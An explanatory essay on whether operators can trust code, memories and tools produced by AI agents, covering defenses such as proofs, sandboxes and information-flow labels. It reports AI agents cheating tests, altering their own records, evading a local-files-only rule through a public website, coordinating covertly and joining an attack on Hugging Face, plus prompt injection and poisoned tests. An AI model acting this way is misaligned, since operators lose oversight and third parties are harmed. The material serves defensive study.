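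The harm can also appear suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A test at round 50 would not have revealed the problem.

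Shao and colleagues tested how agents reuse stored tools in 25 cases, each with two similar tasks. For example, the agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then receive an archive in the second that could place files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, according to a model acting as judge. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool was insecure. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by omitting a check that the new task needed. Reviewing the tools when the agents created them could not have prevented that second group of failures.

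Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated both kinds of test with 11 newer models. They again used 40 memory cases in the same four fields, and they also tried a written reminder intended to make the agents more careful. Averaging their results over the 11 models gives these rates of unsafe answers:

| Field | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
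|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a large exception to the averages, giving no unsafe answers in any field under any of the three conditions. A model can therefore have a memory without learning bad lessons from it. The other models did much worse, and the reminder sometimes worsened their results further. There were only forty cases, about ten per field, so a single answer can change a model's score for a field by about ten points.

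In the tool test, failure rates for the 11 models ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 40% of cases, with or without a reminder to treat its own tools as potentially unsafe. Among the ten models with results for both conditions, the reminder lowered the average from 43% to 35%. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before the agents could store tools, but this comparison is weak because their measure counts only failures in which an agent reuses a stored tool. An agent with no stored tools therefore scores zero by definition. It is unclear how often the same models would have failed with a new tool written for the second task.

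Both sets of experiments suggest how a good lesson becomes a harmful one. The agent saves an action and its result but not the conditions that made the action appropriate, then retrieves the entry later because a new task looks similar. In the tool tests by Liu and colleagues, the system compared the task with each tool's description and offered the three closest matches. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a tool to find names, telephone numbers and other personal details in customer data. The agent then uses the tool to make medical records anonymous, but the tool ignores ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A description such as "finds personal details" fits both tasks, and would reveal the difference only if it listed the details the tool looks for.

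A shared store can spread a mistake to every agent that retrieves the entry. Many agents then hold the same false belief, which is not common knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense because knowledge must be true. Shared lessons can also help. Liu and colleagues let agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could revise their own core instructions. They then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tested the models on 30 web pages containing hidden commands. The share of successful attacks fell for every model. The largest drop was from 53% to 33%, but for two models only one fewer attack succeeded. Many popular posts on the network were about security, which may explain what the agent had learned.

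The same study found that OpenClaw agents saved what they learned in many places, including new notes, logs, Python code, skills and the core instruction file. An operator who checks only the official memory store would miss most of these.

### Channels that agents make for themselves

Agents may also exchange information through channels that nobody planned. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026. Several agents were building a spreadsheet together under an instruction to use only local files. A fault in their environment prevented them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public website for temporary file storage. A developer's diagram of the system would have shown only the agents' local folders. A record of network connections could have shown the website, but an agent's trajectory might not have if a script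 made the upload.

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

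The first messages were mostly questions and requests for help, often from agents whose tasks were impossible because of unnoticed flaws in the test. Later the agents mainly shared information and ideas, especially about ways to cheat. They also divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. The agents also adopted shared terms for coordination, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP.

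A mistake also spread through the board. The agents read the paper that described the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. METR believes OpenAI had not put this check in place, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to get around it, including ways to alter their own records. An isolated agent could have made the same mistake, but the board let the agents build a large joint effort on it.

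The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the messages and files from the main board. This was far more than most outside investigators receive, but it was incomplete because agents had also used smaller boards and other means of communication. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. The three investigators could not read all the material in their six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

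People at OpenAI had seen signs of the problem before July. According to OpenAI's account, an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, and an internal team observed message board activity later that month. But the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what the communication meant. In Halpern and Moses's terms, someone in the company knew about the messages, but the people who had to act did not.

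## Grounds for trusting a newly written program

The ordering agent can know which version of fetch_prices.py it is calling and still lack a good reason to rely on it. People often rely on ordinary software because it has a long record of use. An agent can run a program seconds after writing it, before the program has any such record, so any reason to trust it has to come from somewhere else.

### Trust and related ideas

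Trust is reliance on a component, while trustworthiness is how well the component does what others rely on it to do. A component's authority is what it is both permitted and technically able to do. Provenance is the recorded origin of a program, file or claim, including the inputs that shaped it.

These four often go together, since a program from a known author tends to receive more permissions and less scrutiny. But each can occur without the others, as four invented programs in the wholesaler's shared folder show:

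| Present on its own | Example |
|---|---|
| Trust | The ordering agent uses a currency converter every day. The converter has an outdated exchange rate and no recorded author, and its sandbox lets it do nothing except return a number. |
| Trustworthiness | A correct program for adding sales tax sits unused. It has no recorded author and no permission to run. |
| Authority | A faulty clean-up script of unknown origin can delete any file in the folder, though nobody relies on it. |
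| Provenance | A draft program has a full record of its author and sources. It fails its tests, so nobody uses it or lets it run. |

An operator wants to trust a program as much as it deserves, but can judge that only indirectly, from evidence that depends on other things working properly. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work correctly even under attack. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that these parts traditionally behave predictably, like a processor or the core of an operating system. In many agent systems, the trusted computing base includes a language model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time.

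### Origin

A digital signature shows who produced a file. The signer's computer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. If the harness signs every program the report agent writes, the ordering agent can reject a file that came from anywhere else.

A signature shows who wrote a program only if the signing key stays secret and the ordering agent has the right public key. Even then, it does not show what the program does. The report agent wrote both the original fetch_prices.py and the edited version that returns old prices, so both would have valid signatures. An honest author can also make mistakes or use tools that insert flaws, as in Ken Thompson's argument about compilers, which the next section discusses.

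### Inspection

A person, a model or another program can read a program before it runs. Engineers call it static analysis when another program does the reading. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right yes-or-no answer for every program. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem therefore rules out an analyzer that can take any program and correctly report whether it ever contacts, for example, more than three websites.

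The website example shows why:

1. Suppose that an analyzer could always tell whether a program ever contacts a fourth website.
2. Take any program P and build a program Q, which runs P with its network access switched off and then contacts a fourth website.
3. Q contacts the fourth website only if P finishes.
4. The analyzer's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P finishes. No procedure can determine that for every program (this is the famous halting problem), so the analyzer cannot exist.

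Static analysis remains useful because an analyzer can reject any program it cannot show to be safe. Suppose the wholesaler requires that website addresses appear in full in the code, that every connection go through one approved function, and that the program neither load nor generate further code. An analyzer can check these rules by reading the code, and a program that passes will contact only the listed websites. The analyzer will also reject some harmless programs, such as one that assembles a permitted address from two pieces. These rejections cause little delay when an agent can rewrite the program in seconds, but repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to find a gap in the rules.

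The wholesaler has to trust the analyzer, the approved function and the software that runs the code. The analysis also checks only the property it was built to check. For example, the edited fetch_prices.py would pass because it contacts the right websites.

A model that reads the code can consider broader questions, such as whether the program matches its description. It might notice the line that reuses old prices, but it can also miss it. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a model makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If an attacker submits 100 harmful programs and each has an independent 1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

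### Testing

Tests show how a program behaves in the cases tried. If those cases are a random sample of the ones the program will handle in use, the results also give an upper limit on its likely failure rate. A program with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

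The cases a program has already handled are rarely a representative sample of those it will meet. If it ran on 300 mornings when every supplier's website worked, those runs would not show how it handles an outage. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites the Shellshock vulnerability, which went undiscovered for 25 years in the widely used Bash shell.

The tests can also be flawed. In one experiment, Roesner and Kohno asked self-modifying agents to write programs that fetch web pages. Such programs normally check a website's certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site. But every test server had an untrusted certificate, so a program could pass only by skipping the check. The Hyperagents system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then gave itself instructions that often led it to skip the check on ordinary tasks too. A version of fetch_prices.py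 with this flaw could return a correct table in every test, yet someone who intercepted its connection could change the prices.

### Proof

A proof can cover every case at once. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996, and Necula developed it further in 1997, so that a computer could safely run code from a source it did not trust. In this simplified example, the producer writes the program and the consumer runs it:

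1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. Here, the program may write only to cells 0 to 999 of a table in memory.
2. The producer writes a program that receives n prices, stops if n is greater than 1,000, and otherwise writes the prices to cells 0 to n − 1.
3. A tool called a verification condition generator turns the program and the policy into a formula that must be true if the program is safe. Here it is: for every i, if n ≤ 1000 and 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i < 1000.
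4. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
5. The consumer generates the formula again from the code it received, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

If somebody removes the check on n, the formula becomes "if 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i < 1000". This is false when n is 1001 and i is 1000, so no valid proof exists and the consumer rejects the program.

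Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The consumer has to trust the generator, the checker and the computer, but not the producer. This suits code written by agents, because an unreliable model can search for the proof while a small, fixed program checks it.

However, the specification may be wrong even if it sounds sensible. For example, an empty table satisfies "every price in the table is positive and has a date." A stricter specification could require the program to copy each price exactly as the supplier's page shows it, but no proof about the program could establish that the supplier published the right price.

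Bursuc and colleagues found faulty specifications when they tested how well language models write verified code, a task they call vericoding. Each model received a formal specification and had to write both a program and its proof, usually with five attempts and error messages between them. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because about 63% of the Lean tasks came from a collection that the other two lacked, and those tasks can require several functions that work together. The researchers also read a random sample of the specifications that models had translated between languages, and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. They also had to screen the answers for tricks, such as using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

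Reported success on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 96% in a year. This benchmark is relatively easy because the program already exists and the model only supplies missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% includes every problem solved by at least one of the tested models, and that the best single model reached about 89%. It adds that DafnyBench does not fully test the repair of specifications or proofs within a larger codebase. The models in these tests date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better, but an agent that writes its own specification can still prove the wrong property.

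### Confinement

Confinement limits the damage a program can do, whether or not the program is correct. Under the principle of least authority, also known as least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. For example, fetch_prices.py needs to read three websites and return a table. If its sandbox allows nothing more, even a malicious version cannot read the customer list or place an order. Nobody has to understand the program, but the wholesaler does have to trust the sandbox and whoever set its limits.

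Confinement can fail when a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a "nearly true story" about a compiler that was allowed to write files in its own directory, where it stored statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was the confused deputy because it had both its own authority and the user's, and it used its own to write to the named file when it should have used the user's.

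The same thing could happen with fetch_prices.py if it could write anywhere in the shared folder and let its caller name the output file. A caller without permission to edit the report agent's instruction file could name that file as the output, and the program would overwrite it.

Capabilities prevent this mistake. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The caller would have to pass a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could not pass one it did not have. University lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* describe a practical version, in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and hands the open file to the compiler. The compiler then needs no general permission to write to the directory.

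Confinement does not make a program's results correct. The edited fetch_prices.py returns an old price without exceeding its permissions. Confinement also requires limits that the agent cannot change. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, that let it edit its own settings file. Attackers could use prompt injection, in which hidden commands in a document or web page redirect an agent, to make Amp add harmful commands to the list of those it could run without approval.

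It can also be hard to decide the least authority an agent needs. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the next message may change that task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a website for managing code. The agent needs access to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it may have read untrusted text.

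A model could choose the permissions, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the model might grant more than the task needs. Restrictions can still help a great deal. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent, a language for writing rules about tool calls, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2% to 2.2% in one case.

### Tracking untrusted influence

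In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity. Integrity here concerns whether untrusted data can influence something that should be trusted. A system can track this influence by labeling each piece of data and copying the label to anything derived from it.

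Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the standard rule. Let T mean trusted and U untrusted. If z comes from x and y, its label ℓ is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ gives the less trusted of two labels, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. A program is therefore no more trusted than the least trusted input that shaped it.

Suppose that the report agent reads a supplier's web page to see how the prices are arranged, and then writes fetch_prices.py to extract them:

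| Item | What shaped it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's request | The wholesaler | T |
| The supplier's page | Anyone able to edit the page | U |
| fetch_prices.py | The request and the page | T ⊔ U = U |
| Today's price table | The program and today's pages | U ⊔ U = U |
| A draft order | The wholesaler's stock rules and the table | T ⊔ U = U |

The program gets the label U even if the page was harmless and every line of code is correct, because the page could have contained a hidden command. If the harness may send only orders labeled T, it has to stop the draft and ask a person. Someone could also review the program and change its label to T, which is called endorsement. But tomorrow's table would still be labeled U, because its prices come from the websites.

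A less restrictive policy can treat the parts of an action separately. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent sending a message, where the policy can require the recipient to come from trusted data but let the text depend on a web search. The wholesaler's policy might require the supplier and quantity to come from trusted data but accept an untrusted price if it is a number within a set range. The price could still be wrong, but a number could not easily carry a hidden command.

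The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer has to receive the labels of everything in the prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the result as label explosion, in which so much data carries every label that the labels are no longer useful. An agent that reads one web page might then need approval for every important action.

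The rule also limits only trust based on a program's origin. A valid proof or a secure sandbox works equally well for a program labeled U.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted data from influencing an agent's plan. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A special interpreter then runs the program and prevents untrusted data from changing which steps it takes. The interpreter stores the results of tool calls in variables, which the planning model does not read. A second model, which has no access to tools, handles any step that involves understanding untrusted text.

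For the price report, the plan might be to download three pages, have the second model extract the prices, and combine them in a table. A hidden command on a page could cause a wrong price, but could not add a step that sends someone the customer list. But the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so the report agent could not look at a supplier's page and then write a program to fit it, as it did with fetch_prices.py.

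Kolluri and colleagues estimate that defenses such as CaMeL reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. Costa and colleagues give more detailed figures for a related system, FIDES. Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, but its planning model can read them. If it does, it loses permission to take certain actions.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the model and hidden commands in the data. A basic agent without defenses fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 when the researchers switched off its policy checks, and for none with the checks on. The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

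| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average across the four settings was 84% for the basic agent without checks and 50% for FIDES. A better model narrowed the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

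The perfect security score needs qualification. Costa and colleagues labeled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator would not know in advance where attacks would appear. They also did not count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. A false price in the wholesaler's table could be such an attack.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing agents by completed tasks overstates the drawbacks of these defenses, because the protected agent has to finish without human help while the unprotected one takes actions that a careful operator would want to approve. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that knows the policies and plans around them, and found that it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals. Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data once instead of approving every action that follows.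 If an email lists ten jobs, the person answers one question instead of ten, but has to notice anything harmful in the email at that point.

These systems treat their tools as trustworthy. That is reasonable when developers write the tools, but in a code-writing loop a tool may be a program that an agent wrote after reading untrusted data. The harness would have to store the label of fetch_prices.py with the file's hash and add that label to every result the program returns. Otherwise, the next agent to use the program would treat it as trusted.

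### Requests from other agents

Agents may also trust one another too readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested carried out a harmful request from another agent, even without the tricks attackers often use to get past refusals. This suggests that a model may accept from another agent what it would refuse from a user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which agents follow a coordinating agent's instructions without verifying them, and attacks in which one compromised agent spreads harmful instructions to others through its normal messages.

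The influence rule applies to these messages too. If the report agent has read a supplier's page and then asks the ordering agent to buy 500 cases of olive oil, the request is untrusted, even if the report agent is honest and its signature is valid. The ordering agent should check it against the wholesaler's rules, just as if the supplier had sent the request directly.

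## Trust when the author of the code was itself written by an agent

The wholesaler's review of fetch_prices.py covers only that program. The report agent will write others, following instructions that it edits itself. One bad line in those instructions could put the same flaw into every new program. Computer scientists first encountered this problem with compilers, which translate the source code people write and read into executables that computers run.

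### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a flaw in a compiler for the language C that nobody could find by reading source code. His argument goes as follows:

1. People review source code, but the computer runs the executable that a compiler makes from it.
2. A corrupted compiler can recognize a particular program and add something to its executable. Thompson's version recognized the login program of the Unix operating system and made it accept a password that he knew.
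3. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the addition. But programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to make each new one.
4. A program can contain and print a complete copy of its own text. A corrupted compiler can therefore recognize the compiler's source code as well, and copy both additions into the new executable.
5. Once the attacker has installed this executable, the additions can disappear from the source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler.

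Thompson used a harmless example to show how an executable can hold information that its source code lacks. To make a compiler accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's number, 11, in the compiler's source code and compiles it. Once that version is installed, the programmer can replace the number with "\v", because the compiler now translates the symbol to 11. Every later compiler still makes this translation, although the number no longer appears in the source code.

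Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have put the flaw in another program that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder still to detect. The five steps show that reading the source code is not enough, but they don't show that every other check would fail.

### Checking one compiler with another

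Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed such a check from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. It uses a second compiler, and the person doing the checking need not have written either one. Suppose that s is the compiler's source code, A is the executable under suspicion, and T is an unrelated compiler. If A is supposed to have come from compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, the check has three steps:

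1. T compiles s, which gives an executable B₁. The files B₁ and A will differ, because T translates in its own way, but both should behave as s specifies.
2. B₁ compiles s, which gives B₂.
3. Someone compares B₂ with A, bit for bit.

If A contains no hidden code, A and B₂ were both produced by compilers that behave as s specifies. Compilers that behave identically turn the same source code into the same file, so A and B₂ match. If A contains hidden code that is not in s, B₂ lacks it and the files differ. The hidden code cannot interfere, because A compiles nothing during the check.

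T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this result. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to defeat the check. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on several compilers, including GCC. A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source code, but somebody still has to read the source, because a flaw there would appear in both files.

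Hidden code could also sit below the compiler. In a mailing-list discussion of *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) observed that the chain of trust continues until one accepts something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can reasonably include many of the other components. The check then covers those too, provided T's side of the comparison uses different ones.

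The comparison also requires each compiler to be deterministic, meaning it must produce the same file every time it compiles the same source code. Wheeler recommends first checking that compiler A can reproduce itself by compiling its source code, s. He found that this check often fails in practice because many organizations do not record everything that went into the original build.

### Why the check does not carry over to agents

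An agent that writes programs resembles a compiler, with a specification in ordinary language as its source code. Monperrus, in *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* (2026), took the resemblance literally. A model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent, Claude Code built an agent from it, and that agent then built another from the same specification. Monperrus calls the two agents equivalent in the sense that both would pass the same tests. He also returns to Thompson's question of what to trust, which here could be the specification, the model's weights, the first agent or the environment in which it runs.

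Wheeler's comparison does not work here, because two unrelated agents given the same request will write different versions of fetch_prices.py even when both are honest. A mismatch is therefore not evidence that either agent is dishonest. Even one agent asked twice will usually produce two different files. An operator could reduce that variation by making the model always choose its most probable next word, but a different model would still write different code. The difficulty comes as much from the request as from the model, because "write a price report" leaves many choices open, whereas the definition of a programming language fixes what a piece of source code must do.

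The wholesaler could compare behavior instead. An unrelated agent writes its own version of fetch_prices.py, both versions process a thousand saved web pages, and a program compares the tables they produce. This would catch a version that raised every price by 1%, but not one that skipped the certificate check or changed a single price on a date not included in the pages. Two models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake. Diverse double-compiling remains useful for the ordinary software around an agent, such as the sandbox and the program that runs its code.

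Agents are easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler in one respect. The instructions and tools in a harness are text, and the harness supplies that same text to the model, so there is no separate executable in which an addition could hide. The model's weights, however, are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code.

### Proof before every change

If nobody can check an agent's ancestry afterwards, one alternative is to approve each change only when it comes with a proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he designed in 2003, follows this principle. The machine runs a program p that deals with its environment, and alongside it a search through possible proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, its environment, and a measure of success U. The search looks for a new program p′ for which it can prove, in simplified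 form,

E[U | switch to p′ now] > E[U | keep searching]

where E[U | ...] is the success the machine can expect in each case. When it finds such a proof, the machine replaces its code with p′. The change can affect any part of the machine, including the search for proofs. Because the right-hand side already counts the chance of finding something better later, the machine does not switch too early, at least according to its axioms. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a proven improvement could still make things worse. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some statements are true but unprovable from the axioms, so the machine could miss helpful changes.

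### The Löbian obstacle

A further difficulty appears when the new program will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal theory T, a set of axioms with rules for deriving conclusions, proves the action safe. The agent wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee every action the successor will take and knows only that T will prove each one safe. To approve the successor, it must be able to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe" for every possible action.

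The notation □φ stands for the statement "T proves φ." For every φ of the form "this action is safe," the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ, which states that T is sound about φ. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If T has computable axioms and includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, then T can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ.

The derivation uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or roughly "if T proves this sentence, then φ." Gödel showed how to construct such sentences.

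1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. It proves □ψ too, since it can check its own proof of ψ. From these two it proves φ. T can reproduce this reasoning, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Combining steps 1 and 2, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check this proof, so it proves □ψ.
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves φ.

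A theory that proved its own soundness for every sentence would satisfy step 1 for every φ, including "0 = 1." It would then prove everything, making its proofs worthless. The agent needs soundness only for statements about safe actions, but the result is nearly as bad. The agent could use T to approve the successor only if T already proved every possible action safe, which would make checking them pointless.

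### What can replace full self-trust

The parent can use a stronger theory than its successor. If T₂ contains T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is sound, an agent that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁. That successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker theory, so an agent that starts with 80 levels of theories runs out after 80 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the problem only partly solved and left open how such approval should work for agents that reason with probabilities.

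Another approach keeps the proof checker outside the agent. People accept a small checker as sound and prevent every version of the agent from editing it. Each new version then has to prove a particular property of a particular program, as with proof-carrying code, but doesn't have to prove that its successor reasons well.

To prove that a new coding agent is better than the old one, you would need a formal definition of "better," a usable mathematical description of how the language model behaves, and another of the tasks the agent will meet. No one has these, and that, rather than the Löbian obstacle, is why the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents rely on tests instead of proofs.

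A system that tries enough useless edits will probably find one that passes its tests by chance. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" methods, which limit the risk of a false conclusion however often someone looks at the results. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent built for this kind of assurance, with a frozen base model, a small adapter that steers it, and a harness whose versions the system records. Anytime-valid methods do not help if the tests reward the wrong behavior.

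### Poisoned tests

In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno examined whether an attacker could use tests to do to an agent what Thompson had done to a compiler. The attacker supplies only the tests and cannot change the agent, its harness or its model. They tried this on the three self-modifying systems, using small sets of programming tasks. These included the poisoned tests from the previous section, which a program could pass only by skipping the certificate check, and clean tests that it could pass with the check in place.

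The Darwin Gödel Machine modified itself over 12 generations, SICA over 4 and Hyperagents over 5. The resulting agents then wrote programs for ten neutral tasks, three times each. These tasks involved fetching data from ordinary websites, with no reason to skip the check. The table shows how many of the 30 programs skipped it in each run.

| System and model | After poisoned tests | After clean tests |
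|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | No result reported |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | No result reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine come from an altered version. In preliminary trials, the original never wrote a tool that could carry the flaw into later programs, apparently because its instructions favor general improvements over fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno rewrote those instructions so they could study the rest of the process, a change their attacker could not have made. They believe the original's resistance was accidental, since nobody wrote its instructions with security in mind.

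The attack failed even on the altered version with two of the three models. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b created a tool that produced insecure code by default, but it never used the tool on the neutral tasks. Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that handled certificate problems safely or skipped the certificate check only on request. But it wrote insecure code every time in SICA and Hyperagents, so an attack that fails against a model in one harness may succeed in another. The experiments usually varied the model and the harness together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

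In SICA and Hyperagents, the flaw was in written instructions, some of which looked reasonable. In SICA, for example, Sonnet 4.5 told its later versions to provide a way to turn the check off "when needed," and they turned it off in every program. A reviewer who read only the instruction could have approved it without realizing how the model would apply it.

The habit also spread to tasks that looked different, such as installing a package or fetching a user's picture, where contacting a website was only a small part of the work. Of each contaminated agent's 15 programs, between 13 and 15 skipped the check when the task mentioned a secure connection, and between 10 and 15 skipped it when only the web address indicated one. The original agents never skipped it. A contaminated Hyperagents agent reliably skipped the check even in a function named secure_fetch.

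Other flaws spread less consistently. After poisoned tests involving digitally signed data, agents from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine failed to check signatures in 43 of 48 programs, compared with 35 of 48 for Hyperagents and 15 of 48 for SICA. Attempts to plant a deliberate backdoor mostly failed. Only one run produced an agent that inserted the backdoor into neutral programs, in 12 of 30 cases.

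These experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Each condition had at most two runs, and 30 programs from one agent are not 30 independent trials of the attack. Every task in a poisoned set encouraged the same flaw, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among many ordinary ones would have the same effect. The certificate flaw is also conspicuous, and ordinary code analysis tools could find it.

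Roesner and Kohno also found an unintended weakness in the Hyperagents test setup that sometimes let Sonnet 4.5 recover the hidden tests and reference answers from the project's version history. They fixed it before their main runs on Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem.

### Removing the flaw

Thompson's compiler reinserted its flaw each time somebody compiled clean source code. To see whether contaminated agents would also stay contaminated, Roesner and Kohno took one from each system and let it continue to modify itself with four different sets of tests. One was CWEval, an existing benchmark of secure programming, to which they added a certificate task. Another set specifically penalized programs that skipped the check. They again counted insecure programs out of 30:

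| Tests used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval with a certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests aimed at this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tests made almost no difference because a program that skips the certificate check still passes when every certificate is valid, so the agents had no reason to stop skipping it. The security benchmark failed because its added task did not mention a secure connection. The agents therefore passed that task about half the time without using the contaminated tool or instruction, and they continued to use it on tasks that did mention a secure connection.

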